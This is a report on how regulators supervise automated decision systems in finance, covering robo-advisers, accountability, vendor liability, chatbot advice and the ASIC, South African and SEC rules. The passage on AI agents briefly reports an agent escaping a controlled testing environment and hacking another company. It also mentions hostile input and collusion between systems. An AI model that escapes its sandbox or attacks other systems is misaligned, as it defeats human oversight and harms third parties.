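# Regulatory oversight of automated decision systems: monitoring, testing and human accountability in finance and other sectors

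## What does it mean to supervise a machine that makes decisions?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or a transaction, or recommends one to a person who then decides. Lenders use such systems to score applicants, insurers to set premiums, brokers to trade, hospitals to read scans and public agencies to assess claims for benefits. Regulators in these fields roughly agree that someone must test the system before it is used, someone must monitor it while it is in use, and someone must answer for what it does. This principle can be called supervision of machines.

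An ordinary piece of investment advice shows where each part applies. A robo-adviser is a service that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio by algorithm, with little or no human contact. Suppose a 40-year-old with £20,000 in savings signs up with one. Her experience follows the typical process described in *Demystifying Consumer-Facing Fintech* (Paterson, Miller and Lyons, 2023). She fills in a questionnaire about her goals, expectations and appetite for risk. The software turns her answers into an investment profile, matches it to one of the firm's existing portfolios and recommends, say, 60% in share funds and 40% in bond funds. If she accepts, the firm invests her money, and in many services the software then keeps buying and selling to hold the portfolio within the limits for her profile. The software usually follows yes-or-no rules that people wrote by hand, though it is often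 labelled "AI".

Before any real customer uses the software, the firm tests it on invented ones and checks whether the results would suit them. It especially uses difficult cases, such as a retired man who ticks the highest risk box or a couple who need their money back in eighteen months to buy a house. Baker and Dellaert, in their 2017 working paper *Regulating Robo Advice Across the Financial Services Industry*, recommend such cases as one way to check whether a robo-adviser is well designed. Assessing whether a model works as intended, and where its limits lie, is usually called validation. It must cover the questionnaire as well as the matching rule, because no human adviser is there to notice that a customer typed her yearly income into the monthly box. It must also cover how the screen presents the options. Baker and Dellaert cite an experiment in which merely changing the order of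 a list of insurance plans changed which plans people chose.

Monitoring starts when a customer signs up and continues for as long as the firm holds her money. Staff look for odd patterns in the recommendations and later carry out outcomes analysis, which compares what the system produced with what then happened. People manage the system throughout. They decide which portfolios to offer, what counts as "cautious", and whether a fund that pays the firm a commission may rank higher, and someone needs the authority to switch the system off.

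### From supervising staff to supervising software

None of the three parts is new. In 2021 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of market regulators, encouraged its members to require much the same of firms that use machine learning. Under the measures listed in Mondaq's *IOSCO Issues Guidance On Artificial Intelligence And Machine Learning*, senior managers oversee development and controls, and the firm repeatedly validates results in calm and stressed markets and employs people with enough expertise to challenge the algorithms. In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, issued final guidance with twelve practices. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), they start with the board of directors and include testing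 and continuous monitoring, both in proportion to the risk of the use.

Regulators supervised people long before they supervised machines. Baker and Dellaert group the traditional tools for regulating financial intermediaries by purpose. Licences and education are meant to make intermediaries competent, disclosure and anti-fraud rules to keep them honest, and standards of conduct to make them recommend suitable products. All of these tools assume that the intermediary is a person who can take an exam, choose whether to lie, and lose their livelihood.

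Software breaks the assumption in two ways. First, a human adviser who misunderstands a pension rule harms only her own clients, but if a robo-adviser contains the same mistake, every customer who gives the relevant answers gets the same bad advice. Baker and Dellaert think this risk is different in kind from any posed by thousands of individual advisers, particularly once hundreds of thousands or millions of people choose products through the same or similar models. Second, a manager can ask an adviser why she recommended a fund, then retrain or dismiss her. The threat of dismissal has no effect on software, and with some systems nobody can reconstruct the reason for an answer. So regulators look for a person behind the software who can be questioned and disciplined.

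Scale also helps the supervisor, because one thorough examination of an algorithm covers all of its customers. An examiner can run the same hard case through it a hundred times, which would be impractical with a human adviser. An examiner can also verify that a ranking rule ignores commissions, which nobody has managed to do with human brokers.

In 2026 it was still unsettled how far the analogy between AI and staff should go. The FSB's June draft told financial institutions to treat AI as "synthetic employees", but the final version dropped the phrase. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB instead wants firms to recognise that AI agents do not reason as humans do and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The change seems right, because a manager who thinks of software as a junior colleague will look for the mistakes a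 junior colleague would make and may miss others.

### Four kinds of system

Systems built on fixed rules are the easiest to inspect. A supervisor can read a rule such as "if the customer is over 60, hold more bonds" and challenge it. Baker and Dellaert believed that most or all robo-advisers of their day worked chiefly this way. These systems go wrong in cases the rule-writers did not foresee. A rule that treats a gap in employment as a sign of insecure work will be wrong about a parent who stayed at home with a baby. Software with five customer profiles will assign one to every customer, including those who fit none. Paterson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether advice by category meets a legal duty to suit the individual client.

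A statistical model derives its rule from past data. A lender's model, for example, might find that certain combinations of facts tended to precede default. These facts help predict default but need not cause it, and often even the model's developers cannot interpret its rule. The supervisor then has no written rule to challenge and must judge the model by its results, which can worsen over time because of drift. Drift is a change in the data or the world that makes a once sound model less accurate. Fraudsters change their methods, products change, and customers change their habits, so a model that passed its tests two years ago may be wrong today even if no one has altered it.

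Generative AI, which produces text or other content, may answer the same question differently each time. This undermines testing, because a good answer in a test is only weak evidence that later answers will be good. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), adds that a firm may have to show why it treated one customer differently from another, and cannot do so if it cannot reconstruct the basis for an answer. Generative models also produce convincing but false statements. A bulletin on the legal commentary site Mondaq, in its account of IOSCO's 2026 guidance, notes that developers cannot fully specify the behaviour of generative AI in advance, the way they do with ordinary software. The provider that develops the model may also change it after the deployer, the firm that uses it, has finished testing.

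An AI agent can take actions, such as making a payment or a trade, within limits that a person sets. A reviewer can reject a bad recommendation, but a payment may be gone before anyone reads the log. Agents can also have access to sensitive data while reading outside material, some of it hostile, and they interact with other systems in combinations that nobody has tested. IOSCO mentions collusion between systems and failures that spread from one to another. CNA links policymakers' alarm partly to a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In finance, over half of the firms in an industry survey cited by Mills were piloting or deploying agents, mostly within a limited scope and under human oversight.

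A system's risk depends on more than which of these four kinds it belongs to. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework for AI that emphasises the consequences of a system's actions, the system's autonomy and the effectiveness of human oversight. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can initiate customer transactions, which may present more risk than a far more sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The kind of system still affects how it is supervised. The OCC accepts that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary, or if an update or a new prompt changes its behaviour.

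### Where the person sits

Autonomy needs a scale, and 2026 produced two that regulators now use or discuss. IOSCO's comes from a toolkit for supervisors of May 2026 and has four levels, which the Mondaq bulletin sets out:

- Human in control: the system cannot act on its output, and the person uses it or ignores it at will.
- Human in the loop: the system acts only if a person approves.
- Human on the loop: the system acts unless a person disapproves.
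- Human out of the loop: the system acts with no human involvement.

Mills describes five roles for the human, ordered from least to most machine autonomy. An operator uses AI as a tool, for instance to summarise the terms of a product. A collaborator plans and acts with the AI, perhaps refining a comparison of savings accounts. Mills describes the consultant in two slightly different ways. In one, the AI recommends and the human decides. In the other, the AI leads and the human gives guidance, as when the AI builds a plan for switching accounts and asks for preferences. An approver signs off key steps, such as a transfer the AI has prepared. An observer sets limits in advance and monitors what the AI does within them.

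The customer with £20,000 turns out to sit in several places, depending on the moment and on whose role one asks about.

| Moment | Person | IOSCO's level | Role in Mills |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reads the recommendation and decides | Customer | In control | Consultant |
| A variant in which an adviser must approve the portfolio before she sees it | Adviser | In the loop | Approver |
| The software rebalances while staff watch and can stop a trade | Firm's staff | On the loop | Observer |
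| The software rebalances and staff read the log next day | Firm's staff | Out of the loop | Observer |

The last two rows show that the scales do not match. Mills counts a person as an observer whether they can stop a trade or only learn of it afterwards, while IOSCO treats these as different levels. In the top row, the customer is in control, but she uses the service because she cannot judge investments herself, so her control does little to protect her from bad advice. Unless an employee sees the recommendation first, no expert checks it before she invests, and she has to rely entirely on the firm's testing and monitoring.

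The term "human in the loop" is also used loosely. Regulators quoted by Paterson and colleagues want one for robo-advice, but they mean someone who understands the algorithms and can review the advice, which is much less than approving every recommendation. Paterson and colleagues see little value in such a person if the tool's design makes it hard to oversee or control. The levels describe only where the person stands in the process, so evidence is needed to show whether reviewers catch errors, even under decent conditions. For agents, the FSB's approach is that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval.

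### People, products or neutral rules

Regulators could continue to supervise the people and firms that use the software, which is how the law already covers robo-advisers provided by licensed firms. Baker and Dellaert show that this approach is not enough, because a regulator can hold a firm to a standard of competence only if it can tell whether the firm's algorithm is competent. That requires understanding the model, the data about customers and products, the way the screen presents choices, and the underlying computer systems. They propose that regulators ask for evidence that the algorithm performs on hard cases and for an account of the alternatives its designers rejected. A regulator staffed by lawyers cannot do much with the answers, so they advised hiring data scientists and psychologists while the market was small.

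Baker and Dellaert also warn against holding software to a higher standard than the humans it replaces, and argue that a well-designed robo-adviser should beat most humans at matching people to mass-market products. They admit that specifying "well designed" biases the comparison in the software's favor. Both disclose ties to the industry. Baker co-founded a company that makes insurance robo-advisers, and Dellaert sat on the supervisory board of a large online insurance broker. Their warning is still sensible, since the realistic alternative for many customers is a fallible human adviser or none.

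A second approach treats the algorithm as an industrial product. Jakob Thomä, then at the 2° Investing Initiative, compares finance with aviation, where the law requires both a sober pilot and a safe aircraft. He argues that financial rules have mostly covered people, the equivalent of the pilot. His "prudent algorithm principle" would require a financial institution to identify, for each algorithm, the outcome it informs, how it could threaten the public goals attached to that outcome, the audit that would prevent this, and a fail-safe to stop the damage from spreading. The institution would be legally liable for the results. For the robo-adviser, the threat might be that the software sells the same fund for every customer in the same hour. The audit might then be a large simulation of falling markets, and the fail-safe a cap on automatic sales.

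This approach is attractive because a supervisor does not need to know why an algorithm does what it does, as long as its effects are harmless. But the comparison with aircraft is weaker for newer systems, because a supplier's update can change them fundamentally overnight. Mediocre pension advice is also harder to recognise than a crash. Thomä concedes that firms need some understanding of how their algorithms act and react.

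The third approach keeps the duties technology-neutral, so a recommendation must be suitable whether a person or a machine makes it. IOSCO holds firms responsible for their products and services whether or not they use AI. Mills finds Britain's overall framework sound, including the regime that makes senior managers personally accountable, and says firms asked for clarity about it rather than a replacement. The pace of AI development is a good argument for neutrality. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and the review's publication in July 2026, and a rule written for any one of them would already look dated.

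Neutral duties are weak at the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need a regulator's authorisation and those that do not. A neutral duty on advisers does not protect people who take advice from something that is not legally an adviser. Around 26% of respondents in the review's consumer research trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few knew that the formal routes to redress would not apply. IOSCO reported in March 2025 that some regulators were applying existing frameworks to AI while others were writing new ones. These approaches overlap, because "take reasonable care" means little for an algorithm until somebody specifies what care involves, usually as a list of tests for the machine.

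### Law, rule and guidance

The consequences for a firm that ignores that list depend on whether it appears in a law, a rule or guidance. Legislatures pass laws, and courts enforce them. Regulators make rules under powers granted by law, and a firm that breaks one can face a fine or lose its authorisation. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the rules or what it considers good practice, and departing from it is not in itself an offence.

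Most of the recent documents on AI in finance fall into the weakest class, or below it. The June draft of FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states on its opening page that the board's decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or obligations. IOSCO's toolkit offers its member authorities practical tools for overseeing firms, and Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes it as "non-binding, non-prescriptive". The OCC addressed its framework to its own examiners and stated that it creates no enforceable standard; banks need not use it to assess themselves. The Mills Review has even less force, because it is a set of recommendations that the FCA's board may accept or reject.

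Firms read regulatory guidance closely even though it isn't binding, because examiners use it to decide what to check. It can also become a standard in court. When the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, described effective practices for digital advice in 2016, Baker and Dellaert expected injured customers to cite them as the standard a careful firm should have met. Such claims would still rest on binding duties that long predate the software, which are to manage conflicts of interest, take reasonable care and give suitable advice.

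## Who answers when the machine is wrong?

Suppose the robo-adviser puts most of the customer's £20,000 into share funds, although she told it that she would need the money for a house deposit next year. The market falls and she loses £4,000. In Britain the firm must answer to her, because it holds the authorisation and owes her the same duties whether a person or a program picked the funds. She can complain to the firm and then, at no cost, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay compensation. The regulator may also ask which of the firm's managers should have prevented the loss. Settling her complaint and deciding which manager was responsible are both harder if another company supplied the software. If she took the advice from a general-purpose chatbot instead, there may be no authorised firm to complain about.

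### The firm and its managers

The firm's own responsibility rests largely on the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules in force since July 2023. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes avoiding foreseeable harm. This is a demanding requirement for a firm that uses software, because the firm has to test the software to foresee the harm it could cause. A firm that never ran an invented customer with a one-year horizon through the questionnaire can hardly claim that the loss was unforeseeable.

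The Senior Managers Regime makes individual managers accountable as well as the firm. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other authorised firms since 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of his or her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A software failure alone does not make the manager liable.

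It is hard to say which steps are reasonable for someone who did not build the system and could not read its code. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, writing when there was no guidance specific to AI, looked for part of the answer in past cases about introducing new IT systems. In one such case, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts in 2018 to a new platform run by a sister company, and many customers lost access to their money. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. Although he had not written the faulty software, the regulator faulted him for failing to make sure that TSB supervised its supplier properly and had enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

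For the robo-adviser, this suggests that the responsible manager must have asked what the tool is for, seen evidence that it works for the customers who will use it, and made sure that somebody can stop it, though she need not find the bug herself. Addleshaw Goddard likewise concludes that boards and senior managers must think carefully about the use of each new AI tool.

British rules do not create a specific post for AI, so each firm decides who is responsible for it. IOSCO's 2021 measures are more specific. They encourage regulators to require firms to designate senior managers to oversee the development, testing, deployment, monitoring and control of machine learning. These managers should designate a suitably senior person or group, with the relevant skills, to approve the first deployment and every substantial update. Approval of updates probably matters more now than it did in 2021,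 because a supplier can change a model without the firm doing anything.

The regime may become lighter. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) described a bill in July that would move much of the detail out of statute and leave regulators to write it into their own rules. But the pressure for change has little to do with AI. The firms Mills heard from were mainly unsure how to comply as they automated more.

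### What the FCA expects of them

In January 2026, Davidson (2026) reported in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* that lawyers were urging the FCA to close gaps that could leave managers liable for AI failures. Others thought it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for systems they did not fully understand, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026). The FCA considered it reasonable to expect managers to understand the systems.

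The FCA promised examples after a recommendation from Parliament's Treasury Committee. It published them on 19 October 2026 in *AI in financial services* (2026), which draws on its supervision of firms and its trials with them. The publication has 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) points out. The FCA's publication covers tools that a firm built or bought, tools embedded in other products, and tools that only help staff to decide.

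Mondaq (2026) sets out who should own the risk. The board decides the firm's overall strategy and risk appetite, and receives regular information on outcomes. Individual senior managers are accountable for AI in their own business areas and own its risks from the design stage onwards. Under this approach, whoever runs the advice business is accountable for the robo-adviser and cannot leave it to the head of technology. Compliance, risk and audit staff need the expertise to challenge the system and the authority to intervene.

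The FCA expects a senior manager to understand an automated system well enough to oversee it and challenge the people who run it, and to seek expert help where she needs it. She does not have to master the technical detail. How much she needs to understand is still largely a matter of judgement. A manager who can say when the software is likely to fail and who would notice probably understands enough, but one who can only repeat the supplier's accuracy figure does not.

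The case studies give a reason to start governance at the design stage. Some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them, according to The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to raise them or challenge decisions, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. The Paypers (2026) mentions a firm that instead set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment.

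The FCA also warned that putting a human in the loop, a control many firms rely on, does not automatically reduce risk. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the fullest account of the warning, explains that firms can come to depend on manual review and feel falsely reassured while the fault in the model remains, and that the review can become box-ticking. Mondaq adds that a firm relying on people to catch bad outcomes should consider changing the model or how it uses it. For example, if the robo-adviser's reviewers keep correcting the same mistake about house deposits, the firm should fix the questionnaire.

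Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained that the publication sheds little light on what the regulator expects. He has a point, particularly about the Senior Managers Regime. The examples of good practice describe what careful firms do, but not how far a manager can fall short before a fine becomes likely. The FCA may have to clarify that in its first enforcement case about AI.

### When someone else built it

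Much of this software comes from outside the firm. In a Bank of England and FCA survey published in October 2026, third-party systems made up 39% of the AI systems firms reported and 53% of those they rated highly material. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that these detailed results come from 105 firms and do not describe the whole sector. For highly material third-party systems, 81% of respondents relied on the vendor's assurance and on contracts.

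That figure does not show that the firms did nothing else, but it is concerning given that the FCA had criticised firms a week earlier for accepting vendors' assurances without testing them. The FCA holds firms accountable for the AI services they outsource, so a firm cannot use a contract to transfer the duty it owes customers to its supplier. At most, the contract can let the firm recover money from the supplier later. Britain's competition authority likewise says in its guidance on customer-facing AI agents that a business remains responsible for what an agent does, even when a third party provides it.

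The FCA suggests that firms negotiate a right to notice when a supplier changes its model. One firm had to redesign its product because the underlying model was retired. A large bank can probably get such a clause, but a small adviser buying access to a popular model on standard terms may have no one to negotiate with. The industry body TheCityUK asked for clarity on exactly this kind of case, where unregulated technology companies form part of the supply chain. (Banks have their own methods for validating a vendor's model, and the EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers and deployers.)

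Courts and tribunals outside finance have begun to deal with the same problem. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, as another page of the same website made clear, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, rejected this argument, saying that it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about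 C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The sum is tiny and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. But the tribunal applied ordinary law about careless statements, and a bank would struggle to explain why its own chatbot should be treated differently. The tribunal also did not expect Moffatt to check one part of the website against another, so a firm may not be able to rely on a correct document elsewhere on its site.

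*Mobley v. Workday* raises the opposite question, whether a person harmed by a system can hold its maker liable. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated their traditional task of rejecting or advancing candidates to its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, open to rejected applicants aged 40 or over, without deciding whether the software discriminates.

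The agency theory depends on what the software does. A company that sells a spreadsheet is not an agent of the employer who uses it to sort applicants, and the judge drew a distinction of this kind. The more of the decision a vendor's product takes over, the weaker the vendor's claim that it only supplies a tool. An employer is still responsible for its own liability when its agent is liable too. Four British regulators took a compatible position in a joint statement of October 2026, saying that an AI agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

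### When no authorised firm gives the advice

In all these cases a business had used the software to deal with its own customers or applicants. Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot where to put her savings is in a different position. Advising people on particular investments is a regulated activity under British law, and a business that does it without authorisation can commit a criminal offence. A website gives guidance rather than advice if it explains that an index fund spreads money across many companies, because it supplies facts and leaves the choice to her. It gives advice if it tells her that someone of her age with her plans should put £20,000 into a named fund.

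Since April 2026, authorised firms have been able to offer targeted support, which falls between guidance and full advice. Only they can use it. It lets them go further than guidance allows by suggesting a course of action designed for a group of customers with similar circumstances, without assessing each customer in full. For example, a firm might suggest investing to customers who have kept large sums in a current account for years.

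General-purpose chatbots may fall outside financial regulation. In October 2026 Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee that tools giving general information, with no individualised recommendation, are unregulated. But a single conversation can move from one to the other. A user might ask what an index fund is, mention her age and savings, and then ask which fund to buy. It is debatable whether the provider is then in the business of advising on investments, because it built a general tool, has no fund to sell, and often states in its terms that the output is not financial advice. The user therefore cannot count on the Ombudsman or on the compensation scheme that protects customers of failed firms.

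Many people do not seem to know this. Yonder Consulting surveyed more than 5,000 people with everyday bank accounts for the Mills Review in April 2026 (FCA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *Report Issued By The Mills Review* (2026), about 16% said they used AI to help with their personal finances, mostly to explain, summarise or compare. That is fewer than the roughly 26% who said they trusted general-purpose tools for financial advice. A lack of protection if something went wrong worried 67%, and 32% named protection as a factor in whether they would adopt AI services, more than named any other factor.

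In October the FCA added that only 40% recognise that they have no recourse if such advice goes wrong. COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice* gives this as a share of people who use AI for advice, but The Paypers gives it as a share of consumers. COVER's version is more worrying because it would mean that most of the people taking the risk do not know about it.

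In the first of his seven recommendations, Mills asked the FCA to "secure and adapt" the perimeter. Lawyers expected a review within three to six months of his July report. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave its answer in the speech that launched the October examples, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. The answer, she said, was "not simply to expand our remit" but to make the existing boundary clearer (Rusu, 2026). She called on AI providers to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to what their models produce. Mondaq could not tell whether this was a voluntary request or the first step towards a rule. It notes that the FCA might be able to make such a rule under the designated activities regime, which allows it to make rules for some activities of businesses it does not authorise.

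The first argument for extending the regulatory perimeter is fairness between competitors. An adviser at an authorised firm is subject to suitability rules, the Consumer Duty and the Ombudsman, while a technology company can answer the same customer's question without being subject to any of them. Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and financial advisers, wanted any change to keep a level playing field for regulated firms, according to Investment International's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*.

 

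The case is stronger because a flaw in one popular chatbot can affect millions of savers. A disclaimer only warns users that they have no protection.

There are decent arguments for waiting. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Financial Services* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Rathi justified the absence of AI-specific rules by saying that the technology changes "every three to six months". A definition based on today's chatbots could soon be outdated. Only 9% of consumers use traditional advice, so without a chatbot most people would turn to a search engine or a relative. If providers were liable for every answer about money, they might refuse to give any. Rathi also told MPs that a change to the perimeter may eventually be necessary, but that society and Parliament should decide.

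Waiting on the legal definition seems defensible, provided that the FCA treats disclaimers as an experiment. It already has a baseline, since about 40% of users know they have no recourse. If that share stays near 40% after providers add the warnings, the clearer boundary will have failed to achieve its purpose. The quality of chatbots' answers also matters, because the case for intervention is weaker if the advice is usually good.

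### Blame without control

Nobody may be held accountable for a chatbot's mistakes, but inside authorised firms the danger is that the wrong person is blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human nearest an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology, even if that person had little control over it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand with confusing information. Much of the later discussion focused on the pilots' errors and less on the automation that had left them in that position.

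The objection clearly applies to some people in finance. An employee who approves 200 of the robo-adviser's recommendations a day has little time for each, cannot change the model and may not know how it works. The firm would learn nothing about its questionnaire by blaming her for the house-deposit case.

A senior manager has more control than that employee or the pilots. She can delay the launch, pay for more testing, hire more reviewers or choose another supplier. Defenders of personal liability reply to Elish that the regime is meant to influence these decisions, because a manager who might be fined has a reason to demand a stop switch and a proper test before customers use the system. The reasonable-steps test also limits the unfairness, since her liability depends on what she did with the control she had.

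The evidence that liability changes what firms build is thin. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's own 2020 evaluation of the regime, most firms surveyed reported better behaviour, but they were describing themselves to their supervisor, and the survey was not about software design. Liability may also lead managers to collect vendor certificates and meeting minutes that protect them without making the product any safer. The effect depends heavily on what regulators accept as reasonable. The TSB decision is encouraging because the regulator examined whether anyone had checked the supplier's assurances.

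Elish's objection is strongest where the supplier controls the system. If a provider changes its model without notice, the named manager could have avoided the harm only by never using the product. Sometimes a rule should make her refuse a system she cannot control. But if every supplier offers the same terms, refusing means going without such a system, and the company that could fix the fault will often not be supervised by any financial regulator.

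## What must a firm do when software gives its customers financial advice?

A British firm whose robo-adviser puts a customer's house deposit into share funds may have to show that it took reasonable care, but it must largely work out for itself what that care involves. Regulators in Australia and South Africa have specified the steps involved. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees investment advisers in the United States, covered similar points in less specific terms. American enforcement cases show what happened when firms skipped some of these steps.

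### Three texts and their legal force

The fullest text is *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016), known as Regulatory Guide 255, from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). The guide is not law. ASIC uses "must" for duties that already exist in law, and "expect" or "should" for how firms would generally meet them. A firm can meet a duty in another way, but ASIC warns that it is more likely to make inquiries if a firm does not do what it expects. ASIC made minor updates in 2021 and 2022, and the guide's web page, *RG 255 Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016), still offered it for download in September 2026.

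South African law requires much of what ASIC only expects of Australian firms. Section 38 of Board Notice 194, the Registrar of Financial Services Providers' *Determination of Fit and Proper Requirements, 2017* (2017), has applied since May 2018 to firms that give automated advice. Its wording, which appears in Acts Online's *Amendment of the Determination of Fit and Proper Requirements, 2020* (2020), follows ASIC's closely, in places almost word for word. South Africa's online law library lists the June 2020 version as the latest.

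The American text has the least force. The SEC (2017) described its staff's guidance on robo-advisers as "suggestions" and accepted that some would not apply to every firm. Anderson, Burns and colleagues (2017) summarised the guidance for their law firm's clients in *SEC Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update for Robo-Advisers*. The suggestions explain advisers' binding duties under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 to give suitable advice and disclose all material facts. Those duties still applied in 2026, but it is less certain how much weight SEC staff would now give to suggestions written years before ChatGPT.

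### Before the first customer

ASIC expects a firm to write down the purpose, scope and design of its algorithm, including any decision rules. For the customer who needs her £20,000 next year, the relevant rule might be "if the client needs the money within three years, put none of it into share funds". When the rules are written down, someone who cannot read code can ask why the limit is three years, or notice that the rule is missing.

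ASIC wants firms to have at least one person who understands the "rationale, risks and rules" behind the algorithm, even if another company built it, but does not expect every firm to understand the code. South Africa goes further and requires the firm's staff to also understand the assumptions in the method and any "preferences or biases" in it.

The firm should also filter out people whom the software cannot serve. A human adviser who hears about a large credit card debt can discuss repaying it instead of investing, but software that only builds portfolios will build one anyway. In an example from ASIC, a tool that does not consider mortgages should tell the client so, ask whether she would like advice about repaying hers, and send her elsewhere if she would. If a client says that she cannot bear any loss but picks the riskiest option, the firm can point out the conflict and let her correct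 it, contact her, or filter her out. SEC staff likewise suggested a feature that alerts the client or the firm to inconsistent answers, and asked firms to consider whether their questionnaires gather enough information to support a recommendation.

ASIC adds that it is more likely to scrutinise a model that gives advice to every client who tries it. This is a good test of whether a firm's filters work, because a regulator can apply it without understanding the algorithm, and because the firm loses income from each client it turns away and so has a reason to make its filters weak.

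ASIC allows narrow advice. In one of its examples, a client with $7,500 uses a tool that only builds portfolios of exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares). The tool states at the start that it will not consider whether he should repay debt or keep a cash reserve, and it explains the general benefits of those options. He must agree to these limits before continuing. Even after he agrees, the tool checks his answers and can turn him away. ASIC does not think fine print is enough, and it encourages firms to test whether clients understand the limits.

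The firm also needs a written test strategy, with test plans, cases, results, a record of how it resolved each defect, and final results. ASIC expects robust testing before the first client receives advice and regularly afterwards. If the software recommends putting 60% in shares in the house-deposit case, the tester records a defect, a developer fixes the rule, and the tester reruns that case and those that passed before, to check whether the fix broke something else. SEC staff also suggested back-testing, or running an algorithm on past market data to see how it would have performed. South African firms must test their filters as well as the algorithm. This makes sense because a filter that lets everyone through produces no error message.

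### After the launch

Software usually changes after a firm tests it, so ASIC expects the firm to control changes, prevent unauthorised access, and keep records describing every change over the past seven years, perhaps by storing each version. South African firms must be able to "reconstruct" changes. If a client complains in 2026 about advice she received in 2021, the firm can find out why she received it only if it can establish which rules the software applied that day. Firms must also update an algorithm when circumstances change, for instance after a new tax law. SEC staff were more concerned with what clients are told, and suggested a policy for disclosing changes that may materially affect clients' portfolios.

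Tests on invented clients cannot cover everything that real clients will type, so ASIC expects a suitably qualified person to review a sample of the advice that clients actually received. Reviews should be frequent at first and stricter after any change. ASIC warns against a "tick-a-box" exercise and wants reviewers to use their own judgement, looking at further information where they need it. South Africa leaves the amount of human review to each firm but requires a written policy on it. (How a reviewer judges suitability from a file, and how many files are enough, are harder questions with their own literature.)

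A firm needs to be able to suspend its advice when someone finds an error. ASIC expects it to do so if the error is likely to cause a client loss or a breach of the law, and not to resume until it has fixed the defect. In South Africa the firm must have controls to suspend advice whenever it detects an error, even if no loss is likely. ASIC's version seems more workable, because the South African rule, read literally, would cover a misspelt fund name. The weakness of ASIC's version is that the firm judges whether a loss is likely, and it loses business while advice is suspended.

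Suspension does not help clients who have already received bad advice. ASIC expects the firm to identify and contact them, review the advice, and compensate those who lost money. The firm may also have to notify ASIC within 30 days of first having reasonable grounds to believe there is a reportable problem. Neither section 38 nor the American suggestions contain an equivalent duty to remedy the harm, though other laws may require it.

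Compensating clients can be expensive because one mistake affects so many of them. ASIC notes that an insurer may treat many clients' losses from one flawed algorithm as a single claim. If 5,000 clients lose $1,000 each and the firm's policy pays at most $2 million per claim, the firm would have to pay the other $3 million.

### Tax software that did not match its description

Two of the SEC's cases concern tax-loss harvesting, a service that many American robo-advisers sell. Suppose a client bought a fund for $10,000 and it is now worth $9,000. The software sells it, records a $1,000 loss that can reduce her tax bill, and buys a similar fund so she remains invested. If she buys the same or a nearly identical fund within 30 days of the sale, the transaction is called a wash sale, and the tax authority temporarily disallows the loss.

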